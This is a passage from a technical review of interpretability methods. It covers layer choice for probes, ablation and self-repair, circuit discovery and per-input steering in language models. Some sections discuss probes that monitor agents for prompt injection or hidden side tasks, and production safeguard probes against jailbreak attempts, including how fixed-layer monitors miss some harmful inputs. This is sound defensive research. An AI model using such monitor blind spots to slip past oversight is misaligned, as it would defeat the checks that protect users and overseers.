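In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to detect properties such as a word's last letter. In a sentence that contained no question about the word, probes on the word's own tokens predicted its last letter better than simple clues such as its length did. About 73% of that advantage was already present at layer 0, before any layer had processed the text. Much of the information that a probe detects in those tokens at a higher layer therefore came with the tokens themselves.

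When the prompt did ask for the last letter, the probe's accuracy at the position of the answer peaked at about 10% of the model's depth and again in the second half. The early peak was about the same in every model, but the late one was much stronger in the larger models. The best layer to probe can therefore be one of the first few in a small model, while in the larger models it is near the end. In the larger models, the last letter was also easier to decode at the answer position than at the word's own tokens. Acharya and colleagues point out that a linear probe can't show why. The late layers may compute the letter, combine information from several tokens, or convert the letter into a more readable form.

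A probe can also detect a feature that the next prediction doesn't depend on. For example, it may detect an insult quoted in a harassment report even though the model continues with a neutral word. Palit and colleagues traced which components contributed to the toxicity score at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B and removed those that didn't also contribute to the predicted token. The mean score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, but the predicted token didn't change on any prompt. The feature could still affect later tokens, which this test didn't cover.

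### What the choice of layer costs on average

Lee and colleagues measured how much worse a hallucination probe performs when a developer picks its layer by a simple rule. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets. They also averaged the predictions of separate probes at several layers. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

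| Layers the probes read | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.918 |
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
| Best single layer for each model and dataset | 0.952 |
| All layers, averaged | 0.944 |
| Five best layers, averaged | 0.954 |

The best layer was around layer 14 in the Llama model, 16 in the Mistral model and 18 in the Qwen model. Using the middle layer instead lowered AUROC by only 0.011, but small differences can still matter. Lee and colleagues calculate that raising AUROC from 0.941 to 0.954 would remove 15–20% of the false alarms for a probe that had to catch 90% of hallucinations.

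For other properties, the best layer varies much more between models. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect whether the latest tool result an AI agent received contained an attacker's hidden instructions. The best layer was 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B, 7 of 24 in Qwen3.5-2B, 18 of 64 in Qwen3.5-27B and 38 of 78 in GLM-5.2. A developer who scaled the 9B model's best layer in proportion to model depth would start at layer 4 in the 27B model instead of layer 18. The probe would lose little accuracy if it performs about equally well at both layers, and more if it doesn't.

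Dong and colleagues chose each best layer using the same test data on which they report its AUROC of 0.934 to 0.979. This makes a probe look slightly better than it is, because the best layer's score is partly due to chance. To estimate this effect, Acharya and colleagues divided their words into three groups and measured accuracy on each group at the layer that did best on the other two. They then compared this with the accuracy at the layer that did best on all the data. The difference was only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task.

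This estimate has two limits. The probes used to choose the layer had partly trained on the words in the test group, so the choice was not fully separate from the test. Acharya and colleagues also tried only 12 layers in each model, and someone who tries all 78 layers of GLM-5.2 is more likely to pick one that scores well by chance. Still, the effect is small compared with other sources of error. For example, starting the sentence with "In the word" instead of "The word" changed the accuracy of the probes on the word's tokens by 0.02 to 0.05.

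### Why a good average says little about single inputs

An AUROC of 0.952 doesn't show that the feature is present at the probed layer on nearly every input. Suppose a share *m* of the positive inputs carry no trace of the feature at that layer, while all the others score higher than every negative input. A positive input without the feature beats a random negative one half the time, so

AUROC = (1 − *m*) + *m*/2 = 1 − *m*/2

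An AUROC of 0.952 then corresponds to *m* = 0.096, so the best single layer in the tests by Lee and colleagues could contain nothing useful on almost a tenth of the hallucinations. The AUROC could also be 0.952 if the feature were present on all of them but the scores of true and hallucinated answers overlapped a little. The layer-15 probe in the example above would have an AUROC of 0.8, which might look acceptable to a developer who didn't check which harmful requests it misses.

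If two layers with the same AUROC each missed a different tenth of the inputs, combining them should help a lot. The five-layer average was better than the best single layer by only 0.002, which suggests that the five probes mostly make the same mistakes. But the five best layers were usually next to one another, as with layers 17 to 21 of the Qwen model on one dataset. The result is therefore evidence against small shifts between neighbouring layers, but provides little evidence about inputs where the feature appears ten layers later.

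There is some evidence that the best layer to probe depends on the prompt. Acharya and colleagues probed the same words for the same property while varying the question in the prompt, and chose a layer separately for each version. The chosen layers differed in almost every comparison. But near-ties between layers could explain many of these differences, and only scores for individual inputs could rule this out.

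### Probes that read several layers

The simplest way to cover more layers is to train a separate probe at each and combine their scores. Lee and colleagues did this with LayerMix, the five-layer average described above. Each layer has the same influence on every input, so the method dilutes a feature that only one or two layers contain.

Another method joins the states of several layers into one long vector and trains a single linear probe on it. The score is then

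s = w₁·h₁ + w₂·h₂ + … + b

with a separate set of weights for each layer. Because the probe learns all the weights together, it can also use differences between layers. With weights v at layer 20 and −v at layer 12, it reads v·(h₂₀ − h₁₂), which depends only on what layers 13 to 20 have added.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used this design to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They tested a probe that read Claude Sonnet 4 on about 7,000 conversations in which people had tried to get around a model's safeguards, and set its threshold to block 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded when the probe read every layer, and more succeeded when it read fewer layers.

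*A Few Bad Neurons* (O'Brien, Seto and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study of sycophancy, combined sparse-autoencoder features from several layers of Gemma 2 models in one probe. The probe's weights for layer 20 hardly depended on which other layers were included. One weight, for example, was 1.12, 1.13 and 1.11 in three combinations. If the other layers only repeated what layer 20 contained, we might expect the probe to move some of its weight to them. The stable weights may mean that each layer contributed something of its own, although short training could also have left them little time to shift.

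In both designs, the weights are the same for every input. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) lets them vary. Its method, CLAP, takes the states of all layers at the last token of an answer, compresses each to 128 numbers, and feeds them to a small transformer as if the layers were words in a sentence. The transformer's attention can give more weight to layer 12 on one input and layer 20 on another, much as some steering methods choose a layer for each input.

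The improvement was modest. On the most probable answers from five models, CLAP's AUROC was 0.001 to 0.025 higher than that of a linear probe at the last layer and 0.003 to 0.016 higher than that of a small neural network there. When the researchers trained the probes on these answers and tested them on randomly sampled ones, CLAP did worse than the linear probe for Llama 7B. The results of Lee and colleagues show that the last layer is also an easy baseline to beat. Suresh and colleagues report larger gains over probes at various single layers when the questions came from a different domain than the training data. A flexible probe should help most in this case, because a layer chosen on familiar questions could be a poor choice for unfamiliar ones.

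Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, compared four designs, which they trained to detect statements that a model should know to be false:

- The LinearEnsemble probe averages six linear probes, one per layer, at a single token.
- The MLPEnsemble probe does the same with six small neural networks.
- The EFC probe joins the states of the six layers at each token, compresses them, and uses their average over the tokens and how they vary together.
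- The axial probe is a small transformer that alternates between attention across tokens and attention across layers.

One study tested probes on agents instructed to carry out a hidden side task alongside their main one. After each step, it added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared a probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". This may make it easier to know which tokens to probe, because the model has to bring the relevant information to the same few tokens each time. But the information may still arrive at different layers.

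On most of the larger models, the four designs scored within 0.05 AUROC of one another. The exception was Kimi K3, where the axial and EFC probes reached 0.98, the MLPEnsemble 0.94 and the LinearEnsemble 0.89. With thresholds that allowed 1% false alarms, the EFC probe detected the most side-task steps on five of the nine models and the axial probe on two. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, the simple LinearEnsemble did best.

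### Wider coverage or a bigger probe?

A probe that reads more layers usually has more weights, so it may do better because it finds features that a single layer misses, or just because it can fit a more complicated pattern. We can't separate these explanations using the comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, because a linear probe on twice as many layers has twice as many weights. They found that training on more than about a quarter of their data didn't improve the probe. We would expect this if the probe lacked capacity rather than data, so the extra weights may well have helped.

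Hollinsworth and colleagues gave all four designs the same six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth, so their comparison shows the effect of how layers and tokens are combined, but not the effect of covering more of the layers. Parameter count alone doesn't explain the results. On Kimi K3, the MLPEnsemble had 11.0 million parameters but did worse than the axial probe, with 8.1 million, and the EFC probe, with 5.5 million. Those two probes also read many tokens instead of one, which could account for their lead. The MLPEnsemble was at a further disadvantage because its training settings were chosen on a different model and didn't suit Kimi K3 well.

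The tests by Lee and colleagues come closest to separating the two explanations. At the best single layer, replacing the linear probe with a small neural network changed AUROC by at most 0.002. Adding four more layers raised average AUROC by 0.002, so neither extra capacity nor wider coverage mattered much. The choice of single layer mattered more, since going from the last layer to the best one raised AUROC by 0.034.

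A five-layer average, however, weights the layers the same way on every input, so it could miss a benefit that a more flexible probe would gain. Lee and colleagues also trained CLAP, which uses attention across layers, on the same states, but it reached only 0.928, less than a linear probe at the middle layer. They note that CLAP wasn't designed for ready-made answers. It was also trained on a smaller share of the data than the other probes. Its low score may mean that attention across layers is hard to learn from a few thousand examples, even if the best layer does vary with the input.

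None of these studies shows that probes reading several layers do better because features appear at different depths on different inputs, though Lawson and colleagues' results with a shared dictionary suggest this explanation. A fairer test would give both probes the same number of weights, for instance by compressing each of six layers to a sixth of its width and comparing a probe on all six with a probe on one layer at full width. If the feature appears at different depths, single-layer probes at some of the other layers should find it on the inputs that only the six-layer probe caught.

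### The layers that production probes read

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe Google DeepMind probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the states of Gemini 2.5 Flash at one fixed layer in the middle of the model. They compared many ways of combining scores across tokens, but did not compare ways of combining scores across layers. Their results guided the design of probes that Google has since deployed.

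Their main problem was long prompts, where averaging over all the tokens can hide a short harmful passage. Their MultiMax design therefore uses the highest-scoring tokens instead. Averaging over layers can similarly hide a feature that only a few layers contain, and using the highest-scoring layers could help. In both cases, taking the maximum over more places gives more chances for a false alarm.

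The middle layer is a reasonable default because it lost little performance on average in the hallucination tests. The inputs that a probe there misses matter more when the probe's score also determines which inputs get a closer look. In the combined system that Kramár and colleagues tested, a language model checks a request only if the probe's score falls between two thresholds, and the system treats requests with lower scores as harmless without a check. Cunningham and colleagues likewise use a linear probe to monitor every conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier.

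The second check receives only the inputs that the probe flags, so it can correct false alarms but not misses. Lowering the probe's threshold helps if the missed inputs score slightly higher than harmless ones. It helps much less if the feature hasn't appeared by the probed layer. In the invented example, a layer-15 probe can't distinguish harmless requests from the 40% of harmful requests where the feature appears at layer 20. To send half of those harmful requests to the second check, the developer would have to send about half of all harmless traffic as well.

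## What ablation and patching at one layer miss

Researchers usually average the damage from an ablation over a dataset and rank layers by the result. This can hide a layer that matters a lot on a few inputs. In a hypothetical model, removing layer A lowers the right answer's lead over its closest rival by 5 logits on 20% of inputs and has no effect on the rest, so the mean drop is 1.0. Removing layer B lowers the lead by 1.2 logits on every input, so B ranks first. But if the right answer leads by 3 logits on every input before ablation, removing A makes the model wrong on those 20% of inputs, while removing B causes no errors.

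Many real components resemble A. Rushing and Nanda (2024) found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that an attention head typically makes a large direct contribution on only a few tokens, so they often studied each head on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. Csordás and colleagues took maxima in their layer-skipping test for a similar reason. Removing a head also sometimes improved the prediction, so effects in opposite directions can cancel in an average.

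Patching at one layer can mislead in the same way. In the family stories, restoring the state at the changed word stopped working at an earlier layer when the chain was longer. Someone who patched only at a layer between the two cutoffs would conclude that the word mattered in stories with short chains but not in those with long ones.

### When later layers make up for the damage

Even on a single input, an ablation can do less damage than the removed component's contribution would suggest, because later components change their output in response, an effect called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured self-repair in a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. They compared each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top token. The total effect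 is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output from another prompt.

They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since replacing a layer's output should also disrupt later layers that use it. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller. In one example, after they replaced the attention output of layer 18, the attention step in layer 20 contributed more than before. Late feed-forward networks, which lower the top token's logit in the intact model, lowered it less once the attention output that supported the token was gone. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer that contributes 2 logits would seem to contribute only 0.6.

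Rushing and Nanda extended this to single attention heads and ordinary text. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount varied widely between tokens, even for the same head, and sometimes exceeded the original contribution. The neurons responsible varied as well. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that repaired most on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. Some of the repair, perhaps 30%, came from the final normalisation, which divides the state by its size. Removing a head tends to shrink the state, so everything left in it counts for more.

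*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) shows how much an ablation can miss. The study used prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Three attention heads, known as name movers, copy the right name to the output. Removing all three lowered the right name's lead only from 2.57 logits to 2.29, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each group separately.

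One way to find backups is to measure the effect of removing each head, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking picked out the known backups with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. General damage doesn't explain the result, because removing other sets of three heads instead, which disturbed the output about as much, gave an AUROC of only 0.40.

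It is less clear that the backups take over a job. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that later components already respond to the earlier one in the intact model, and that an ablation only changes what they respond to. They studied true-or-false judgements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, where one or two neurons carry just over half of the verdict. They set those neurons to a range of values, which they label λ. At λ = 1 a neuron keeps its normal value, at λ = −1 it takes its value from a matching statement with the opposite answer, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between. In this range, a later component's contribution to the verdict roughly followed a straight line:

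E(λ) = own + γλ

Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of those 68, so these components contribute more as the original signal weakens. For example, if own is 1 and γ is −1, the component contributes nothing in the intact model, 1 at the halfway point and 2 after a full swap. It would look like a backup that switches on after the ablation, although it follows the same rule throughout. This could explain why Gong and colleagues had trouble finding the backups in the intact model. Seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test on the name task in GPT-2 small also fit the rule. But their main evidence comes from one task, and from components they selected for outputs that favour or suppress words about truth.

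Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that whole layers also oppose each other in ordinary runs. In five of the seven model families they studied, all but GPT-2 and Phi, each layer's update tends to point partly against the previous layer's. When they changed the strength of one layer's update, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. In Llama 3.1 8B, there were 12.4 such corrections on average at a line break and 7.6 at the word "sustainability". Removing a layer could therefore do more damage at one token than at another, because the next layer normally cancels different amounts of its update at each.

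### Repaired damage or work done elsewhere?

Suppose removing layer 15 hardly affects a model's answer about the Colosseum. Layer 15 may normally look up the city, and layer 18 may compensate when layer 15 is removed. Or layer 18 may do the lookup on this prompt even with layer 15 intact, as the third view allows. In the first case, the lookup normally happens at the same layer on every input, but the ablation fails to reveal it. In the second, the ablation correctly indicates that layer 15 isn't needed for this prompt.

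Removing the layers one at a time and then together can help. The table gives the average drop in logits in four invented cases, where the lookup contributes 5 logits and nothing else changes.

| How the model does the lookup | Remove layer 15 | Remove layer 18 | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at layer 15, with no backup | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Always at layer 15, with layer 18 as a full backup | 0 | 0 | 5 |
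| At layer 15 on half the prompts and layer 18 on the other half | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Half at each layer on every prompt | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

The last two rows have the same averages, although the location varies in only one of them. Results for single prompts would distinguish them, because each loss would be either 0 or 5 in the third row and always 2.5 in the fourth. If removing layer 15 does nothing on a prompt, removing layer 18 alone on that prompt distinguishes the second row from the third. Gong and colleagues' comparison uses the same principle, but they average each head's effect over prompts, so it can't show whether different prompts rely on different heads.

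*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) reports that which attention heads retrieve information from a text depends on the context. When the researchers disabled the heads in use at the time, others started retrieving, including some of the 20 that do so most often overall. But the replacements didn't retrieve well enough, and accuracy fell from 100% to zero by the time 20 heads were disabled. These results concern heads, so they don't show how far retrieval moved between layers.

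A component that acts as a backup on one prompt may be the usual component on another. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads in GPT-2 small sometimes copy names in ordinary text, even when no heads have been removed. The backups also started copying names when they received the state that the name movers normally read. Rushing and Nanda speculate that several heads can do the same job, and that the first to do it also marks it as done. A later head would then act whenever the job hadn't been marked as done, either because a researcher had removed the earlier heads or because the necessary information arrived too late for them. If so, self-repair would be indirect evidence for the third view. Rushing and Nanda also note that some basic kinds of head, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to have backups.

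### Different circuits for the same computation

Researchers also use ablation and patching to find circuits, the small sets of components and connections that a model needs for a task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the search itself can produce different circuits for two kinds of input, so such differences don't necessarily mean that the computation has moved.

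They gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a copying task. The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model must then produce the target. The task is the same for rare and common words. They divided words into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a control condition with a natural mix. For each model and condition, they ran three searches on fresh prompts, which gave 75 circuits.

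The search method ACDC tests the connections between components one at a time. It swaps the value a connection carries for the value it would carry on a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the repeated ones. If the output hardly changes, ACDC permanently removes the connection.

The circuits did differ by word frequency. In every model, two circuits from the same frequency band shared slightly more of their connections than two from different bands. In Pythia 1.4B, the overlap was 38.5% within a band and 36.6% between bands. Circuits for rare words were also larger in the four bigger models. Someone looking only at the lists of connections could easily conclude that these models copy rare words differently from common ones.

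But the circuit found for one band also largely worked on words from the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections shared by all five conditions and added those found for only one band. In Pythia 1.4B, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the band itself. Only 1–2% of the band-specific connections appeared in all three searches for their band, so most probably reflect noise in the search.

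The circuits look more alike when compared by whole components than by individual connections. The connections common to all five conditions kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia 1.4B, and 71% in the smallest model. Connections found in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of it in the four larger models. When the researchers kept every outgoing connection of the components in the shared core, the core's accuracy rose from 12–62% to 51–99%. Many studies evaluate circuits at this coarser level, which can make an incomplete circuit look nearly complete.

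Redundancy probably explains the differences. If heads in layers 10 and 14 can both copy the target, removing either one does little, so the search drops whichever seems slightly less important and must then keep the other. It might keep the layer 10 head for common words and the layer 14 head for rare ones. The copying would then seem to have moved four layers, although the model does the same thing in both cases.

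Two further tests support this interpretation. In the four larger models, the researchers copied the state at the last position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. The model then produced the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. They also trained small transformers to follow either of two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer. In the six models where direct ablation confirmed that the rules used different components, the same search found circuits that didn't transfer from one rule to the other. The search can therefore detect a real difference, at least when it is this large. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement also found different circuits that mostly transferred, but its circuits for rare words were not consistently larger.

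Predictions settled later for rare words than for common ones, a difference that did not come from the search. With the logit lens, they settled 61–72% of the way through the model for the most common words and 78–90% for the rarest. In Pythia 1.4B, which has 24 layers, the gap was about seven layers with the logit lens and about five with a tuned lens. Yet in the four larger models, the balance between attention and feed-forward contributions shifted by only 1.0 to 2.5 percentage points across the frequency bands.

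That small shift is weak evidence that the work stayed in the same layers, because the balance could stay the same even if all the work moved five layers up. The heads known to copy repeated sequences belonged mostly to the shared core, which is better evidence. Perhaps the same heads copy rare and common words at the same depth, and the model then needs more layers to raise a rare word above its competitors. Bayat Makou and colleagues think the delay is real but don't know its cause. Swapping states at every layer, separately for rare and common words, would show whether the target itself becomes available later for rare words.

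### Tracing a fact and editing it

Patching results have also guided attempts to change what a model knows. In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a method for finding the states that matter for recalling a fact. For the Colosseum, they would add noise to the vectors for its name so that the model no longer answers "Rome", then rerun the noisy prompt with one original state restored at a time to see which states bring the answer back. On average, states in the middle layers at the last token of the subject had a strong effect, especially the output of the feed-forward networks. Meng and colleagues therefore edited the weights of one feed-forward network in that region to change a fact.

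If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work best at the layers where the tracing effect for that fact is largest. Hase and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). Across several methods and kinds of edit, adding the tracing effect to a prediction based only on the choice of layer explained at most another 3.2% of the variance in edit success. Editing five layers at once, to match the number of states that tracing had restored, made little difference.

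The match was slightly better when the edit had to make the model recall the right fact from the noisy prompt, which is closest to what tracing measures, but tracing still explained only about 3%. Using tracing to choose a layer for each fact would therefore probably gain little over using one good layer for all of them.

The tracing results may still be right, because an edit doesn't have to replace the fact where the model stores it. If layer 9 supplies "Rome", an edit at layer 5 could still write "Paris" strongly enough to outweigh it. Restoring a state, like any patch, can also bring back the answer at a layer that only carries the fact forward. Either way, a successful edit at a layer is poor evidence that the model normally recalls the fact there.

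### Reporting the effect on each input

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images, in cases where the image contradicts what the model learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing a group of 21 heads changed the answer on some examples, but on 85.5% of those, removing just one of the heads never changed it. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Ablating heads one at a time and counting only changed answers would therefore miss most of the affected examples in Qwen-VL 7B but find most of them in PaliGemma 3B.

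A difference between inputs can also come from the ablation itself. On the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use, replacing a neuron's value with *v* amounts to

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint between the neuron's values on the two matching statements, and Δ is its value on the other statement minus its value on the current one. If the values are 3 on the current statement and −1 on the other, m is 1 and Δ is −4, so setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −0.5. If they are 3 and 1, the same ablation gives λ = −2, far beyond a full swap. The damage could differ greatly between these two inputs even if the neuron did the same job on both.

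Replacing a component's output with its output on another prompt has a similar problem, because the result depends on which prompt supplies the replacement. McGrath and colleagues used 15 replacement prompts for each ablation and saw substantial variation between them. To check the invented layer A, a researcher could repeat the ablation with several replacements. The effect comes from the inputs if the same fifth of them lose about 5 logits each time, and from the replacements if a different fifth is affected each time.

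Researchers could then group the inputs that pass this check. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) clusters examples by which parts of the model seem to matter for each one, then finds a circuit for each cluster. The paper reports that examples within one task can rely on different mechanisms, which a single circuit for the whole task would merge. Its clusters depend on importance scores that may share the weaknesses of ablation, so researchers would need to test each circuit on the other clusters' inputs, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did with their frequency bands. If the circuits fail on each other's inputs, the clusters probably use different components. The computation has changed depth only if those components do the same job at different layers.

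## Why the best layer for steering changes between inputs

Researchers ablate or patch a layer to learn what the model does there. When they steer, they usually want to change the model's behaviour, so they can use any layer where adding a vector has the intended effect. But the layer that works best on average may work badly on some inputs. Two studies from 2026 therefore tried choosing the layer for each input.

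### Steering vectors and steerability

Both studies use contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Rimsky and colleagues introduced in 2024. A developer collects questions with two answers each, one that shows the desired behaviour and one that doesn't. For example, a question might tell the model that its core goal will change, with "You may" and "I object" as the answers. Write xᵢ for a question and yᵢ⁺ and yᵢ⁻ for its answers. The steering vector for layer *l* is the average difference between the model's states at the last token:

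vₗ = (1/N) Σᵢ [hₗ(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − hₗ(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) describes a careful way to pick the fixed layer at which to add αvₗ. The first step is to steer at every layer with α = 1 and α = −1 and find the layer where the average behaviour differs most between the two. The second is to compare the nine layers around it at strengths from −2 to 2 and look for the one that works best in both directions.

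*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) was the first study to measure how well steering works on each input. For one question, let

m(α) = log p(y⁺) − log p(y⁻)

be the model's preference for the desired answer at strength α. The question's steerability is the slope of a straight line fitted to m at several strengths. If m rises steadily from −4 at α = −1.5 to 2 at α = 1.5, the steerability is 6/3 = 2. A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model the wrong way. The study found that steerability varied between inputs, often because of simple biases towards a particular answer token or position.

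### Choosing a layer for each question

Gadgil and colleagues first use a toy model to show that the best layer for steering can depend on the input. The model has four possible input tokens and represents each as a pair of numbers. Layer 2 replaces negative numbers with zero. A behaviour score then rises by 2 for each unit increase in the first number. The second number has no effect at 0 or 16, lowers the score in between, and raises it above 16. The CAA vector is (1, −6) at layer 1 and (1, 4) at layer 2.

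| Token | Starting pair | Score without steering | Steered at layer 1 | Steered at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −32) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 16) | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | (0, −8) | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| 4 | (0, 16) | −1 | −2 | 4 |

For tokens 1 and 3, the second number is already negative at layer 1, so layer 2 replaces it with zero whether or not we subtract 6. Adding 4 at layer 2 moves it into the harmful range. For tokens 2 and 4, subtracting 6 from 16 moves the number into the harmful range, while adding 4 puts it above that range.

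This toy model performs the same operations at the same layers for every token. The best steering layer can therefore change between inputs even if each computation stays at the same layer.

Gadgil and colleagues steered two real models, Llama-2-7B-Chat (32 layers) and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat (40 layers), on 13 datasets of 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The questions covered subjects such as narcissism, moral philosophy and whether the model would accept a new goal. Steering at the best layer for each question gave 55% higher steerability than steering at the best fixed layer in Llama, and 86% higher in Qwen. The best layers clustered around the fixed one, at an average distance of 3.8 layers in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen. In Llama, where the fixed layer was usually 11 or 13, a layer picked at random would be about eight layers away.

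### How much of the gain comes from picking the maximum

An oracle that picks the best layer for each input can beat a fixed layer by a wide margin through chance alone. Suppose every layer has an average steerability of 1, and incidental details of the wording shift it by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3. If these shifts are independent across layers, the best of 32 layers will average about 1.62, which is 62% better than any fixed layer. In a real model, neighbouring layers tend to do well or badly together, so chance would contribute less.

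When researchers choose one layer for a whole dataset, they can correct for this with held-out data. Doing so hardly changed the results for probes in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) or in the tests by Acharya and colleagues. A single question can't be split this way, but researchers could choose the layer on one wording of the question and measure steerability on a paraphrase.

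Predicting the layer is a better test than the oracle because the predictor can perform worse than the fixed layer. Gadgil and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the best layer from an embedding of the prompt, a vector that summarises its meaning. They needed the desired answers to label the training questions, but for new questions the network receives only the prompt.

| Model | Fixed layer | Predicted layer | Gain from prediction | Gain from the oracle |
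|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.259 | 1.502 | 19% | 55% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat | 1.493 | 1.675 | 12% | 86% |

The predictor achieved about a third of the oracle's gain in Llama and a seventh in Qwen. The share of questions with a positive slope rose from 75% to 85% in Llama, but only from 83% to 85% in Qwen. The predictor also beat the fixed layer when the prompts included added text that was absent from its training data. The best layer must therefore depend partly on features of the prompt. The rest of the oracle's gain could be due to chance or to patterns that the predictor failed to learn from a few hundred examples per dataset.

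The gain was much larger in Qwen3-32B, where predicted layers raised steerability from 0.229 to 0.985. But the fixed layer in that model pushed only 52% of questions in the right direction.

A predicted layer can beat the fixed layer without being the best one for a question. On average, each question's second- and third-best layers, out of 32 or 40, also beat the fixed layer, but the fourth-best didn't.

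Gadgil and colleagues also tested Learn to Steer, a method that keeps the layer fixed and predicts a new vector for each input. It reached a steerability of 2.098 in Llama and 1.888 in Qwen, so adapting the vector helped more than adapting the layer on these questions. Adapting both gave the highest scores, 2.363 and 2.071.

### Steering several layers at once

Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, extended the idea to sets of layers. They steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B, which both have 32 layers, on yes-or-no questions about six traits. For the trait of wanting allies, for example, the matching answer to "I hate helping others" is "No". For each test question, they tried all 4,960 sets of three layers and kept the set that most increased the probability of the matching answer. They call this increase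 the lift.

They also trained a predictor that ranks the layers from the prompt alone. For comparison, they built a fixed set for each trait from the three layers with the highest average effect on the test questions. The table gives the lift in percentage points, averaged over the six traits. It excludes questions where the unsteered model already gave the matching answer a probability of at least 99%.

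| How the three layers are chosen | Llama-3-8B | Aya-Expanse-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, for each question | 32.5 | 21.7 |
| Predicted from the prompt | 30.3 | 15.1 |
| Borrowed from the oracle for another question with the same answer | 29.0 | 14.9 |
| Fixed set with the best single-layer averages | 24.1 | 14.6 |

Nelwan and Wicaksono report that, averaged over traits, the predictor recovered 93% of the oracle's lift in Llama, while the fixed set recovered 73%. In Aya, the predictor recovered 65% and the fixed set 63%. They also compared the two methods on six traits at two settings of steering strength, making 12 comparisons per model. The predictor was significantly better in three of the Llama comparisons and worse in one. In Aya, it was never significantly better, and it was worse in two.

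The comparison with the fixed set is unfair to both methods. Nelwan and Wicaksono chose the set using the answers to the test questions, and the predictor never saw those answers. But the three layers that work best alone may not work best together, so a better fixed set may exist. For three of the six traits in Llama, LayerNavigator, an earlier method that picks fixed layers without steering the model, found sets with a higher lift.

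### Interchangeable layers and layers that do nothing

Many different sets of layers did almost equally well. Taking the three layers with the largest individual effects on a question recovered 93–100% of the oracle's lift for each trait in Llama and 68–98% in Aya, although the oracle often chose different layers. Nelwan and Wicaksono attribute this to the similarity of the steering vectors across layers. The vectors from layers 13 to 19 had an average cosine similarity of 0.65 in Llama and 0.61 in Aya, so adding the vector at layer 15 does much the same as adding it at layer 16. If the best layer is 15 for one question and 16 for another, the difference may matter little in practice.

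The oracle had to select three layers, but in 33% of cases in Llama and 61% in Aya, one of them was among the bottom three, where steering has almost no effect. That layer added at most 0.15 percentage points on average, compared with 7 to 8 points for a third layer from the middle of the model, so the oracle was effectively steering at only two layers.

Part of the oracle's advantage comes from adjusting the strength of steering to the question. It can steer at fewer layers, which makes the push weaker, while the fixed set always steers at three active layers. When Nelwan and Wicaksono repeated the experiment with vectors scaled down as they steered at more layers, the oracle's lead over the fixed set shrank from 8.4 to 3.5 points in Llama and from 7.1 to 4.1 in Aya.

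### Different layers for "Yes" and "No"

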